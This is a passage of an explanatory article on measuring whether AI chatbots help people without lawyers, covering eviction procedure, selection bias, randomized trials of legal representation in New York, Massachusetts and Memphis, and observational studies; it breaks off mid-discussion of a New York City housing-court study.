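# How to measure whether AI helps people without lawyers

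## Why a won case does not show that the help worked

A self-represented litigant, often called "pro se" in American courts, is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. These people have always pieced together advice from court websites, clerks, relatives and internet forums, and many now also ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT what to file and what to tell the judge. Evaluating that help means finding out whether it leaves people better off than they would have been without it. Court files alone cannot answer this, because they record how a case ended but not how it would have ended without the help.

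### Who goes to court without a lawyer

About 20 million civil cases reach American state courts each year, and at least one party has no lawyer in an estimated 75 percent of them, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined the records of 925,344 civil cases, excluding family cases, that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. At least one party, usually the defendant, was self-represented in 76 percent of them.

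A count of cases in which "at least one party" has no lawyer does not show how lopsided many of them are. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) counts filing and responding parties separately for the year to June 2026. In the county courts, where most civil cases are debt collection and some of the rest are evictions, 17 percent of filing parties had no lawyer, compared with 96 percent of responding parties (174,580 of 181,523). The count leaves out Denver's county court and treats a party as having a lawyer even if that lawyer appeared once and then left. In divorce and custody cases, about three quarters of parties on each side had no lawyer. So a debtor or tenant who turns to a chatbot usually faces an opponent with a lawyer, while a divorcing spouse who does so often faces someone who also has none.

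Cost explains much of this. Unlike criminal defendants, Americans in civil cases have no general right to a lawyer (Legal Services Corporation, *The Justice Gap Report 2017*). The corporation funds legal aid groups across the country, but those groups turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who ask for help (*LSC says $2 billion needed*). Eligibility is already narrow, since a family of four qualifies in 2026 only if its income is $41,250 or less. In the survey for the corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 53 percent of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford.

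Even defendants who can afford a lawyer may sensibly decide to go without one, because a lawyer can easily cost more than the amount at stake. Three quarters of the judgments that the National Center for State Courts examined were for less than $5,200. Self-representation is also spreading in federal court, where the rate of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent after generative AI became public (Cohen-Sasson, 2026, *The New Pro Se*).

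### How an eviction case runs

Help can change different things depending on when it arrives, which is easy to see in an eviction because the deadlines are so short. The details below are for California. Other states set different time limits, but the order of events is broadly similar.

The landlord first gives the tenant a written notice with a reason, such as unpaid rent, and may ask the tenant to fix the problem. The flowchart in the City of San Francisco's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction) Procedures* lists a notice period of three days for fixing the problem, and three, 30 or 60 days if the notice simply ends the tenancy. ("Unlawful detainer" is California's name for an eviction lawsuit.) If the tenant pays or fixes the breach in time, the matter ends there.

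Otherwise the landlord files a summons and complaint, the papers that open a lawsuit, and has someone deliver a copy to the tenant. The tenant then has ten business days to file an answer or another formal response, according to the San Luis Obispo Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer / Evictions*. That deadline applies when someone hands the papers to the tenant in person. If another member of the household took them, the tenant gets ten more calendar days, according to Disability Rights California's self-help guide *Eviction*.

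A tenant who files nothing risks a default judgment, which is a judgment against someone who did not respond or did not appear. There is no trial, and the tenant loses the chance to dispute the landlord's allegations. According to the Disability Rights California guide, the sheriff posts a notice to vacate seven to nine days after the default judgment and returns five to seven days later to lock the tenant out.

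If the tenant does answer, the case continues. In San Francisco and San Luis Obispo, the two sides must then attend a settlement conference, and if they don't reach an agreement, a judge or jury decides. According to CSULB's *A Summary of California Eviction Process*, a landlord who wins can ask the judge for papers that direct the sheriff to evict the tenant, and a tenant who wins stays. Either way, the landlord may not change the locks or cut off the power without going through the court. The loser can appeal by asking a higher court to find that the trial judge made a legal mistake.

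Few tenants get as far as an appeal. Stanford University reports that in Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of the tenants in eviction cases failed to file an answer and about a third of the cases ended in default. Nearly 92 percent of the landlords had lawyers, against about 14 percent of the tenants. For a large share of these households, the outcome depended on filing one form by the deadline, so a tool that only helped them do that could matter more than one that writes a good appeal brief.

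### What counts as AI help

People use the term "AI legal help" for products that have little in common. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that do not reflect the rules of any particular court, as the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice* points out in its account of a webinar for court staff. Courts and legal aid organisations have built narrower tools for the public. North Carolina has LIA, British Columbia has Beagle Plus, and Alaska's court system has worked on a chatbot that deals only with probate, the settling of a dead person's estate.

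Other tools are for lawyers, clinic employees or court staff, and the litigant never uses them. At clinics in Middle Tennessee that help people clear their criminal records, AI cut the volunteer lawyers' paperwork from roughly an hour to four minutes, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory. Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise* describes a model built by an eviction clinic at New York University that helps about 15 employees deal with some 50,000 hotline requests. In Los Angeles, a Stanford team is developing software that helps court staff spot legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* mentions a version for consumer debt cases, which benefits people who never showed up.

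The differences matter to an evaluator because each of these tools replaces something else. Speakers at the webinar thought the realistic alternative to a general chatbot was usually Reddit, a relative or nothing, and seldom a lawyer. They guessed that AI was probably better than the relative, but warned that its confident tone makes bad advice harder to spot. For the Tennessee software, the alternative is the same lawyer with a slower form, so the 56 minutes saved help clients only if the lawyers spend them on more clients or better advice. For the court's error checker, the alternative is whatever checking the staff already do. A good result for one of these tools is therefore weak evidence about the others.

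### Lynn White's appeal

The best-known success story is that of Lynn White, who used a general chatbot. She fell behind on payments for her mobile home in Long Beach, California, could not afford a lawyer, and lost at trial. She represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to go through the judge's decisions, research case law and draft her papers. She got the eviction overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. White told her story to NBC News, and Marcus retold it for The Independent in *The new public defender*. Tangermann quotes her in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*: "I never, ever ..."

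White may well be right, but her sentence is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the help, and nobody could observe that. It is also unclear what the alternative was. In Marcus's version, a court-appointed attorney had lost the first case for her. In Tangermann's, she had been working with a local tenant advocacy network and went to the chatbot instead of continuing with it. If the network would have taken the appeal, the chatbot replaced experienced human help that might also have won. If not, she might have given up without the chatbot.

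A very similar story, perhaps the same one, shows how much such details matter. In the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 podcast *Can AI Help You Win in Court?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, described an unnamed California tenant who had won an appeal with AI. The trial court had excluded evidence about a COVID-19 resolution. In a seven-page opinion, the higher court reversed that decision and an award of $55,000 for the landlord's legal fees. McCormack, a former justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, thought that most people in that position would have accepted the loss, and that this tenant could not have got such a result before the technology existed.

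That is a reasonable guess from someone who has read many appeals. On this view, the chatbot helped mainly by making an appeal possible at all. But the trial judge's mistake might have been plain enough that a clumsy handwritten brief would also have won. The tenant had also attended a clinic where a lawyer, Zoe Dolan, taught people without lawyers how to use AI, so some of the credit may belong to Dolan's teaching, and a single case cannot separate its effect from the chatbot's.

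A win also has to be weighed against the number of people who did the same and lost. Dolan called the win the first known victory of its kind, but none of these accounts includes a count of the attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 tenants appeal with a chatbot's help and that 4 percent of them would have won anyway. Even if the chatbot changes nothing, 20 tenants will win, and many of them will sincerely believe it saved them. A reporter looking for a success will find one, while the 480 tenants who lost are harder to find and have less reason to contact a reporter.

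Stories of failure have the same problem. Tangermann also mentions Jack Owoc, an energy drink entrepreneur whom a court ordered to do ten hours of community service after he filed a motion full of citations to nonexistent cases. It's easier to blame a tool for that than to credit it for a win, since few people make up case names unaided. But nobody can tell from Owoc's case how large the risk is without knowing how many people filed with a chatbot's help and had no such trouble.

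### Finding a fair comparison

Nobody can observe the same case both with and without help, so evaluators compare people who got help with people who did not. They use the second group's results to estimate what would have happened to the first group without help. This works only if the two groups were alike to begin with, and often they were not. Selection is a difference between the groups that existed before the help and affects the result.

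Tenants who ask a chatbot about a summons have received it, understood that it is a lawsuit and decided to do something. That already sets them apart from many of the Los Angeles tenants who never answered. The difference can be even larger in debt cases. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of Kings (Brooklyn) and Queens counties in New York City, where the papers reached the defendant by hand in only six percent of cases. Some people who lose by default never knew that anyone had sued them, so they could not have asked a chatbot about it. Anyone who compares chatbot users with all other defendants will mistake the effect of receiving the papers for an effect of the chatbot.

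Selection can also make good help look bad. People with frightening or complicated cases may search harder for advice and still lose more often. An evaluator can adjust for differences that appear in the court file, such as the amount of rent owed, but the file doesn't record how determined a tenant was or how well she read English.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who is offered help. With enough people, both groups will have about the same mix of determination, reading ability and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance would explain is then due to the offer. Lotteries are more practical in legal help than one might expect, because legal aid groups already turn away about half of those who qualify. Courts can take part too. The Stanford team and the Los Angeles court are running a randomized trial of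 a new eviction-notice system, with redesigned paper notices, text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. Stanford University says the team will go on to evaluate its AI tools in the same court.

A trial can randomly choose who is offered help, but it cannot make them accept, so it can estimate two different effects. The effect of the offer (the intention-to-treat effect) is the average difference in outcomes between people who were randomly offered help and people who were not, whether or not they used it. The effect of use (the complier average causal effect) is the average effect on people who used the help because they were offered it.

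In a made-up example, a court picks 500 of 1,000 tenants at random and offers them an AI tool for preparing an answer. Only 200 of the 500 use it.

| Group | Tenants | Avoided a default judgment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the tool and used it | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Offered the tool and did not use it | 300 | 170 | 57% |
| Everyone offered the tool | 500 | 340 | 68% |
| Not offered the tool | 500 | 300 | 60% |

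The effect of the offer is 68 minus 60, or 8 percentage points, which is 40 extra tenants out of 500. If the offer did nothing for those who ignored it, all 40 must be among the 200 users, so the effect of use is 40 out of 200, or 20 percentage points. A quicker way to get this figure is to divide the 8 points by 0.4, the share of people who took up the offer.

A third figure, the 28-point gap between users and the tenants who ignored the offer (85 against 57 percent), overstates the tool's effect. A company with only its own user data might well publish something like it. The tool helped 40 of the 200 users avoid default, but another 130, or 65 percent, would have avoided it anyway. Users were a more capable or more determined group from the start, so about 8 of the 28 points come from selection.

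Dividing by 0.4 assumes that an ignored offer has no effect and that nobody in the comparison group used the tool. The first assumption fails if the letter with the offer also reminds people of their deadline. The second is hard to guarantee when similar chatbots are free.

Which figure to use depends on who is asking. A court deciding whether to print a link on every summons should use the 8 points, because many people will ignore the link there too. The 20 points are more useful to a tenant deciding whether to spend an evening on the tool, but that figure applies only to the kind of people who took up the offer. The trial cannot show what the tool would have done for the other 300, some of whom may have ignored the offer because they could not read it or had already moved out.

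## What randomized trials of lawyers have found

Researchers have tested lawyers much as the made-up court tested its tool, by using a lottery to decide who is offered a lawyer. There are only a handful of these trials, most of them in eviction cases, and their results disagree. In some courts the offer of a lawyer spared many tenants a judgment, and in others researchers detected no difference. The disagreement is more useful to someone evaluating a chatbot than any single number, because much of it seems to come from what help the comparison group already had and what the lawyers had to work with.

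### New York: a lawyer or nothing

In September 1993, a paralegal began approaching tenants for a randomized trial as they waited in line at the clerk's office of Manhattan's Housing Court to respond to claims for unpaid rent. The paralegal asked whether they had a lawyer and, if they had none and were poor enough for legal aid, whether they wanted one. Those who did met a legal aid lawyer, who checked that they faced eviction and might benefit from representation. A research assistant then handed the lawyer a numbered envelope with a card inside that determined whether the tenant got a volunteer lawyer or went back to the same place in line.

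*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports that there were 134 tenants in each group by the following June. The volunteers came from 17 law firms and were not housing specialists. Legal aid staff trained them and worked with them at every stage, and a staff paralegal handled the welfare side of each case.

About 32 percent of the tenants whom the lottery assigned to be offered a lawyer had a final judgment against them, compared with 52 percent of the comparison group, so the offer reduced judgments by 20 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) runs from about 8 to 32 points. People usually quote a larger difference, 22 percent versus 51 percent, which compares tenants who had a lawyer with tenants who didn't, regardless of their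 lottery group. Only 56 percent of the lawyer group got a lawyer, while 4 percent of the comparison group found one on their own.

Dividing the 20 points by 0.52, the difference between the groups in the share who had a lawyer, gives an effect of use of about 38 points. This is larger than the 29-point gap between 22 and 51 percent. Selection made the tool look better than it was in the made-up example, but here it seems to have hidden part of the lawyers' effect. Legal aid staff at first set aside the simpler cases for advice or a paralegal's help. They stopped because they could not find a principled way to tell who could do without a lawyer, but many of the tenants they had already sorted never got one, so the lawyers ended up with the harder cases. The 38 points may still be too high, because the calculation assumes that the advice and the paralegal's help had no effect.

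Lawyers also kept people from dropping out of their cases. Everyone had originally come to court to respond, but about 28 percent of the comparison group defaulted or failed to appear at some point, compared with 16 percent of the lawyer group. Cases in the lawyer group took longer, about 111 days instead of 82. But 13 percent of them led to further motions after the judgment, such as a request to delay the eviction or undo a harsh settlement, compared with 29 percent in the comparison group.

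The effect of having a lawyer could be larger or smaller elsewhere than it was in this trial. The program looked for cases in which a lawyer could make a difference, which would make the effect larger than for tenants in general. But the court sent all the cases to three judges known for being fair and willing to help people without lawyers. Tenants in the comparison group may have done better than they would have with other judges, which would make the effect smaller.

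### Massachusetts: a lawyer or help with the forms

Tenants in the control group of the New York trial were offered no legal help. Many people who might use an AI tool have at least some help available, so it also matters how much a lawyer adds to that help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two eviction trials in Massachusetts that compared full representation, in which a lawyer takes on the whole case, with limited assistance, which covers only part of it.

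*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes a trial in which most of the lawsuits went through a specialized Housing Court north of Boston. Tenants in both groups first attended a clinic of one to two hours or met a staff lawyer. Those whose landlords had already sued also got help filling out an answer and a discovery request, which is a formal demand for information from the landlord. In Massachusetts, sending that request on time also postpones the trial by two weeks.

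The lottery then selected 85 people for an offer of full representation. The other 99 were referred to a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the hallway and in mediation on the day of a hearing but would not argue in court or file motions. People offered full representation received an average of 12.4 hours of lawyer time, and the others received an estimated 1.7 hours.

Seven times as much lawyer time made no statistically significant difference to whether people kept their homes, how much money changed hands or how much of the court's attention the cases took. The two groups' averages were close on almost every measure. But the trial was small, and by a rough calculation, if the full offer had raised the share of people who kept their homes from 45 to 55 percent, a trial of this size would have found no statistically significant difference about three times in four.

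Greiner and colleagues defend small trials by arguing that legal aid is so scarce that only large effects justify the extra hours. If ten more hours for one tenant don't produce a large improvement, a funder might do better to give those hours to other tenants. This is a reasonable way to allocate lawyers' time, but it isn't evidence that the ten hours had no effect.

The companion trial, in an ordinary District Court, had a very different result. Almost everyone in both groups attended a how-to session and got help with the same kinds of forms. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) that about two thirds of the tenants offered full representation still had their homes at the end of the case, compared with about one third of the others. This trial also had fewer than 200 cases, but a gap of more than 30 percentage points is unlikely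 to be due to chance.

### Why two nearby courts gave opposite answers

One explanation is how the Housing Court worked. Almost no case reached the judge until the parties had been through "mediation" with a Housing Specialist, a court employee. Housing Specialists answered legal questions, investigated facts, proposed settlement terms and predicted how the judge would rule. An earlier version of the Housing Court paper puts "mediation" in quotation marks because few mediators have so much power. If the two sides still disagreed, the judge pressed them to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that became lawsuits had an evidentiary hearing of any kind.

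In the District Court, mediation was rare, and the court sent people straight into the hallway to negotiate with each other, according to slides by Greiner and colleagues comparing the two courts. A tenant negotiating alone with the landlord's lawyer is in a much weaker position than one whose settlement goes through someone who knows the law. So the Housing Specialists may have given every tenant in the other court some of the help a lawyer would have provided.

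A less cheerful version of the same explanation is that the court's routine left the lawyers little room to do their job. Greiner and colleagues point to two trials that Stapleton and Teitelbaum published in 1972, in which young people facing delinquency charges got either the offer of a lawyer or no help. The offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56 to 40 percent in a court given the name "Zenith" but made no discernible difference in another, "Gotham." Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that Gotham's informal, judge-centered procedures had discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

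If the Housing Specialists were good at protecting tenants, a court could copy their approach and save money on lawyers. If they mostly pushed everyone toward the same settlement, tenants in both groups may have done equally badly. Greiner and colleagues were uncomfortable concluding definitively that the limited program had achieved as much as aggressive full representation would have.

Who got the lawyers may matter as well. If a lawyer makes a big difference to one tenant in five and little to the rest, the average effect will depend heavily on how well the program finds those tenants. The Boston bar task force behind both projects wanted to reserve full representation for people who especially needed it: those with a disability connected to the eviction, those whom the landlord accused of a crime, and those at risk of a serious injustice without a lawyer. The slides describe proactive,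 individualized intake with screening in the District Court project. In the Housing Court project, Greiner and colleagues could not tell how closely the lawyers had followed the plan.

All of these explanations fit the results, and two trials aren't enough to tell them apart, because the projects differed in several ways at once. I would read the contrast differently if each court had also had a group that got no help at all.

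 Neither court did, so the trials cannot show how much the clinic and the forms achieved by themselves.

In the 137 Housing Court lawsuits, only one tenant lost by never appearing, a far smaller share than defaulted in Los Angeles. An hour or two of instruction and a completed form may be enough to keep most people from defaulting, or people who contact a legal aid office and attend a clinic may have been unlikely to default anyway.

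### Unemployment appeals: no more wins and a longer wait

A person denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a hearing officer, and an employer can appeal if the state grants benefits. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied about 200 claimants in Massachusetts who had asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision. A lottery determined who was offered representation.

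The offer of representation had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed the decision by about two weeks on average. Some claimants the bureau turned away found representation elsewhere. This is called contamination. People in the comparison group use the same or similar help, which makes the two groups more alike than the evaluator intended. Greiner and Pattanayak could not reach a firm conclusion about whether actually having a representative helped people win.

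A representative might add little here because hearing officers question the witnesses themselves, so a claimant who comes alone does not have to run the case. People who seek out a law school clinic may also be better than most at speaking for themselves.

Whether a delay helps someone depends on the case. Two more weeks before a judgment gives a tenant more time at home, but a claimant waiting for a first payment goes without income for that time. An evaluator who counts more days until a decision as a benefit in one type of case therefore can't assume they are a benefit in another.

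### Memphis: a lawyer with and without rent money

The Memphis trial is far larger than the other eviction trials described here, and tenants there face much harder conditions. In the surrounding county, 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants have lawyers in eviction cases. Tennessee law gives tenants who owe rent few defenses. They can cite a landlord's failure to make repairs only if they gave notice of the problem before they stopped paying.

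*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) studies a lottery that offered lawyers to tenants facing eviction. A local nonprofit, The Works, Inc., sent postcards to every address with an eviction filing and advertised by email and on government websites. The online application took less than ten minutes. Tenants could enter the lottery if they had an eviction case against them, a court date far enough away for a lawyer to act, and no lawyer from another program. The main analysis compares 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer with 833 who instead got an email with generic information about their rights.

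Sixteen lawyers took the cases. Two worked full-time for the nonprofit, and nearly all the others were solo practitioners or came from small and mid-sized firms, according to The Works, Inc.'s *Right to Counsel* (2025). The outside lawyers mainly worked in fields such as estates and personal injury. They received brief training and were told to begin by asking for a continuance, which postpones the case. Each case cost the program $250 to $325.

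About 61 percent of the tenants offered one of these lawyers got one. Over the whole trial, the offer reduced the rate of eviction judgments within 180 days by 14 percentage points, from 61 percent in the comparison group. Actually having one of the lawyers reduced it by 23 points. Lawyers also reduced the amount tenants owed under judgments by an average of $1,196 and raised the share of cases that ended in a settlement or dismissal by 17 points.

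Those averages combine two very different periods. Until December 31, 2022, Memphis had a $100 million pandemic program that paid tenants' overdue rent and usually some future rent. A lawyer could speed up the payment and use it to bargain, by telling the landlord that the money would come if the landlord dropped the case. The trial continued after the program closed.

Caspi gave the newest figures in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of the Harvard Law School podcast Proof Over Precedent. While rental assistance was available, 63 percent of tenants who were not offered a lawyer had a judgment against them after 180 days, compared with 20 percent of those who got one. Offering a lawyer lowered the judgment rate by 24 percentage points. After the assistance ended, tenants with lawyers still had fewer judgments at 30 days, but by 180 days the two groups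 looked the same.

The interview does not include margins of error, so the table below uses the 2024 version of the paper, which reports a somewhat smaller effect for the first period. The effects are changes in the share of tenants with a judgment after 180 days, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Period | Tenants | Judgment rate without an offer | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
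|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rent money (March to December 2022) | 674 | 57% | −21 (−29 to −13) | −37 (−50 to −23) |
| Without rent money (January to November 2023) | 466 | 67% | −6 (−14 to +3) | −8 (−22 to +6) |
| Whole trial | 1,140 | 61% | −14 (−20 to −8) | −23 (−32 to −13) |

The 2023 figures are too imprecise to show whether lawyers helped without rent money. The confidence interval for the effect of using a lawyer includes both zero and a reduction of 20 points, which would be a worthwhile benefit. There is stronger evidence that lawyers became less effective. The effect of using one shrank by 29 points, with a confidence interval from about 10 to 48.

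### Was it really the rent money?

The lottery randomized who got a lawyer but not when the rental program ended, so something else that changed in January 2023 could have contributed to the drop. Caspi and Rafkin make a good case that the money was responsible for much of it. They registered their plan to compare the two periods on December 21, 2022, before the program closed, so they did not choose the split because it gave a striking result. They found that the offer of a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting rental assistance by 24 percentage points. Lawyers kept asking for postponements at about the same rate after the program closed, so they had not simply stopped trying.

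Another test uses only data from 2022. If lawyers helped mainly by getting tenants the money, their effect should shrink once the analysis adjusts for who received it, and it did. In the 2024 version, this adjustment accounted for 41 to 72 percent of the difference between the two periods, depending on the method. Rafkin put it at about 50 percent in the 2026 interview. The rest of the difference remains unexplained. This analysis rests on stronger assumptions than the lottery does, because tenants who got the money may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

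In Memphis, the combination of rental assistance and lawyers seems to have mattered. The lawyers could offer the landlord the money and got the landlord to drop the case in return. In *Lawyers Aren't Rent*, Brodie and Bowman (2023) come close to arguing that tenants need money and not lawyers, pointing out that three quarters of eviction cases are about unpaid rent. But Caspi and Rafkin cite other research, some of it Rafkin's own, in which rental assistance alone had only small effects on evictions.

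Caspi and Rafkin think this might also help explain why earlier trials disagreed. Lawyers in the New York trial, decades before the pandemic, could also negotiate for emergency rental assistance. In the interview, Rafkin's best guess was that the availability of such money explains a little over half of the variation between studies. There are too few studies to treat this as more than a hypothesis worth testing. A more recent trial in California does not resolve this, because its results were mixed and Caspi and Rafkin have doubts about its validity.

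In Memphis, a properly randomized trial could easily have misled evaluators, depending on when it ran. A trial that ended in December 2022 would have shown that lawyers prevent a great many evictions, while one that began in January 2023 would have shown that they delay evictions and do little else.

### What tenants thought a lawyer was worth

Many tenants valued lawyers highly in 2023, even if lawyers did little to prevent judgments that year. Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of money up to $1,000, and carried out a few of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The average tenant valued a lawyer at $691. About 40 percent preferred a lawyer to $1,000, although applicants' average income was only about $1,400 a month.

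Some of these tenants expected too much from a lawyer, but the average stayed above $600 after Caspi and Rafkin adjusted for mistaken beliefs and careless answers. When the researchers asked tenants what a lawyer would do for them, 63 percent mentioned less stress, 56 percent mentioned help with negotiating, and only 39 percent mentioned fighting the eviction in court. One tenant, who used a wheelchair, knew he would have to leave whatever happened. The delay gave him time to find an accessible apartment and avoid homelessness, and he said he would have chosen the lawyer over $1,000.

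The usual way to value the program would be to estimate how many judgments it prevented and how much those judgments would have reduced tenants' earnings. That gives $75 per tenant, about a ninth of the $691 that tenants themselves said it was worth. Neither figure includes landlords' losses, and the $691 reflects what tenants hoped for when they applied, before they had dealt with a lawyer. Still, a program can be worth something to people even if it doesn't change the judgment rate.

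It is unclear whether a chatbot would provide the same relief. Tenants who showed more trust in the program's lawyers in a game with real money also valued having a lawyer more. They may not trust a document on their phone as much as a person who stands next to them in court.

### Help that stops short of a lawyer

The Memphis trial also tested help closer to what a chatbot could give. Another lottery picked about 200 of the applicants who had not been offered a lawyer, and they were offered a meeting with an eviction counselor, who was a social worker or law student. Counselors coached tenants on handling their cases but did not go to court or talk to the landlord.

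In the 2026 interview, Caspi said that this kind of help had not been sufficient, but he was rightly wary of reading too much into that. Many tenants heard from a counselor only long after their case was over. In the 2024 paper, Caspi and Rafkin reported that the lawyers' effect hardly changed when they added the counseled tenants to the comparison group. This is weak evidence that counseling did nothing, because those tenants would make up only about a fifth of the enlarged group. Even if counseling had cut judgments by 20 points, the group's average would have moved by only about 4. The trial therefore provides little evidence about good advice that arrives on time.

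A Kansas trial compares lawyers with written self-help materials. According to a preview at the end of the same Proof Over Precedent episode, the researchers wanted to know whether clearing a criminal record helps people find housing and keep jobs. They could not randomize whose record a court would clear, so they randomly gave people either full representation or materials, expecting that more of those with a lawyer would get their records cleared. The preview does not include results. This design can show how far materials fall short of a lawyer, but not whether they are better than nothing, because everyone gets one or the other. The Massachusetts eviction trials have the same limitation.

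The clearest results are about help from a lawyer, so they are less useful for judging AI. A chatbot that explains the law and drafts papers is much more like a clinic or a packet of materials than a lawyer.

### What carries over to a chatbot

There is no good way to estimate what fraction of the effect in one of these trials a chatbot would achieve, because the lawyers did several jobs at once and a chatbot can do only some of them.

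Drafting is an obvious task for AI, but help with drafting was not enough in the District Court trial. Tenants there already had help with their answers and discovery requests, and those who weren't offered a full lawyer were still about twice as likely to lose their homes as those who were. In the Housing Court trial, people with limited assistance did about as well as those with full representation, but they also had a lawyer beside them in the hallway and a court employee steering the settlement. A drafting tool would provide neither, so that result doesn't show that the tool alone would work as well.

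Asking for a postponement, or continuance, looks more promising. Delay was the main thing lawyers in Memphis still achieved after the rent money ended, and the request is a fairly simple document. When the podcast's host, Jim Greiner (who also ran the Massachusetts trials), asked whether the job required a law degree, Caspi agreed that limited help with filing for a continuance might be more efficient. A chatbot could plausibly give that help. It could also help tenants apply for rental assistance, which required leases and records of overdue rent that many people would struggle to put together.

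A lawyer's ability to persuade the landlord is harder for AI to replace. Caspi thought lawyers helped partly by making a tenant's promise to pay believable. A polite letter that anyone could have generated gives a landlord less reason to wait for the money.

The measured effect depends on the comparison group as much as on the tool. A chatbot is more likely to show a large effect if the comparison group gets no help, as in New York, than if it gets help from a clinic. If the comparison group is free to use ChatGPT, the chatbot may show almost no effect, even if both tools help. Each result would be correct, but each compares the chatbot with a different alternative, so a claim that "the tool reduced evictions by 10 points" means little unless readers know what help the other tenants had.

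Everyone in the eviction trials had already acted on the problem by standing in line at the courthouse, contacting a legal aid office or filling in an online application. The trials therefore provide very little evidence about tenants who would otherwise never respond, although simple help with an answer might matter most to them.

An evaluator can at least prepare for the problem seen in the Memphis trial. Before the first tenant enters the lottery, the plan should list the outside help that could make the tool more or less effective, such as rental funds, mediators and lawyer-for-the-day programs, and someone should record when each starts or ends. If a fund is due to close during the trial, the plan should specify separate analyses for the periods before and after, and the evaluator should enroll enough people for both. The 466 tenants who entered the Memphis trial after the money ended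 were too few to distinguish a useful effect from none.

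## What observational studies of lawyers add, and how selection misleads

The Memphis trial, the largest of the eviction trials, had only 1,140 tenants in its main comparison. Court records cover hundreds of thousands of cases, so most research on lawyers uses them to compare people who had a lawyer with people who did not. These studies are called observational because the researchers observe who got a lawyer instead of deciding it. Depending on whom they compare, the evidence they provide ranges from almost none to nearly as strong as a randomized trial's.

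### Why the raw comparison misleads

Kansas City, Missouri, has offered free lawyers to tenants facing eviction since June 2022. KCUR (2023) reported that the program's lawyers had taken 2,056 cases that year by December 20. Of the 1,506 that had closed, 79 percent ended in a dismissal or a ruling for the tenant. The Beacon (2021) cited a study from Hennepin County, Minnesota, in which tenants with a lawyer were twice as likely to stay housed.

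Poppe and Rachlinski (2016), in *Do Lawyers Matter?*, reviewed studies from nine areas of law and found that people with lawyers did better in all of them except juvenile court and perhaps claims for government benefits. They conclude that lawyers help, but acknowledge that most of the studies cannot rule out that stronger cases are more likely to have lawyers. People may be more willing to pay for a lawyer when they have a case they could win, and lawyers may prefer promising cases. Even studies of a single court can reach different results. In New Haven, a 1973 study found that lawyers made eviction cases longer and had no measurable effect on the results, while a 1995 study found that tenants with lawyers did better.

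An invented example shows how far selection can distort the raw comparison. Suppose strong cases succeed 60 percent of the time without a lawyer and weak cases 20 percent, and that a lawyer raises either rate by 10 percentage points. Lawyers mostly take strong cases, so 80 of every 100 cases with a lawyer are strong, compared with 40 of every 100 without one.

| | Strong cases that succeed | Weak cases that succeed | Overall success rate |
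|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases with a lawyer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62% |
| 100 cases without a lawyer | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 36% |

The raw gap is 26 points, although no client gained more than 10. The other 16 points come from the mix of cases. Without their lawyers, the people in the top row would still have won 52 of their 100 cases, because so many of those cases were strong.

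Comparing strong cases only with other strong cases would give the right answer, 70 percent against 60 percent. But court files don't record how strong a case is, so adjusting for the facts they do record can remove only part of the 16 points.

Greiner and Pattanayak also complain that many studies never specify when a person counts as having, or not having, a lawyer. This matters a great deal in eviction cases, because a tenant who never responds to the lawsuit loses before a lawyer could step in. After the program began in Kansas City, roughly three quarters of eviction judgments there were defaults. The tenants in KCUR's 79 percent had all filled in a request or phoned a hotline, so comparing them with everyone else credits the lawyers with the effect of seeking help.

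A better comparison group would be tenants who made the same call and were turned away. There are many of them, since one of the program's legal organizations estimated that it had been declining nearly 30 percent of requests. The organizations accept a fixed number of cases each week and decline the rest, so whether a tenant was refused may have depended more on luck than on the strength of the case.

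### When people in the worst trouble get the help

Selection can also make helpful lawyers look harmful. This can happen if people look for a lawyer mainly when they are in serious trouble. If 40 percent of the cases with a lawyer are strong, compared with 80 percent of those without one, and lawyers still add 10 points to every case, the success rate is 46 percent with a lawyer and 52 percent without.

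Something like this seems to have happened in New York City. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, analyzed 727,692 eviction cases that landlords filed between January 2016 and June 2019. They first compared tenants with and without lawyers, adjusting for many facts about the case, the building and the neighborhood. Tenants with lawyers were 7.3 percentage points less likely to get a possessory judgment, which gives the landlord the right to take back the home. But the courts also ordered them to pay more money, which is surprising because a tenant's lawyer would normally try to reduce that amount.

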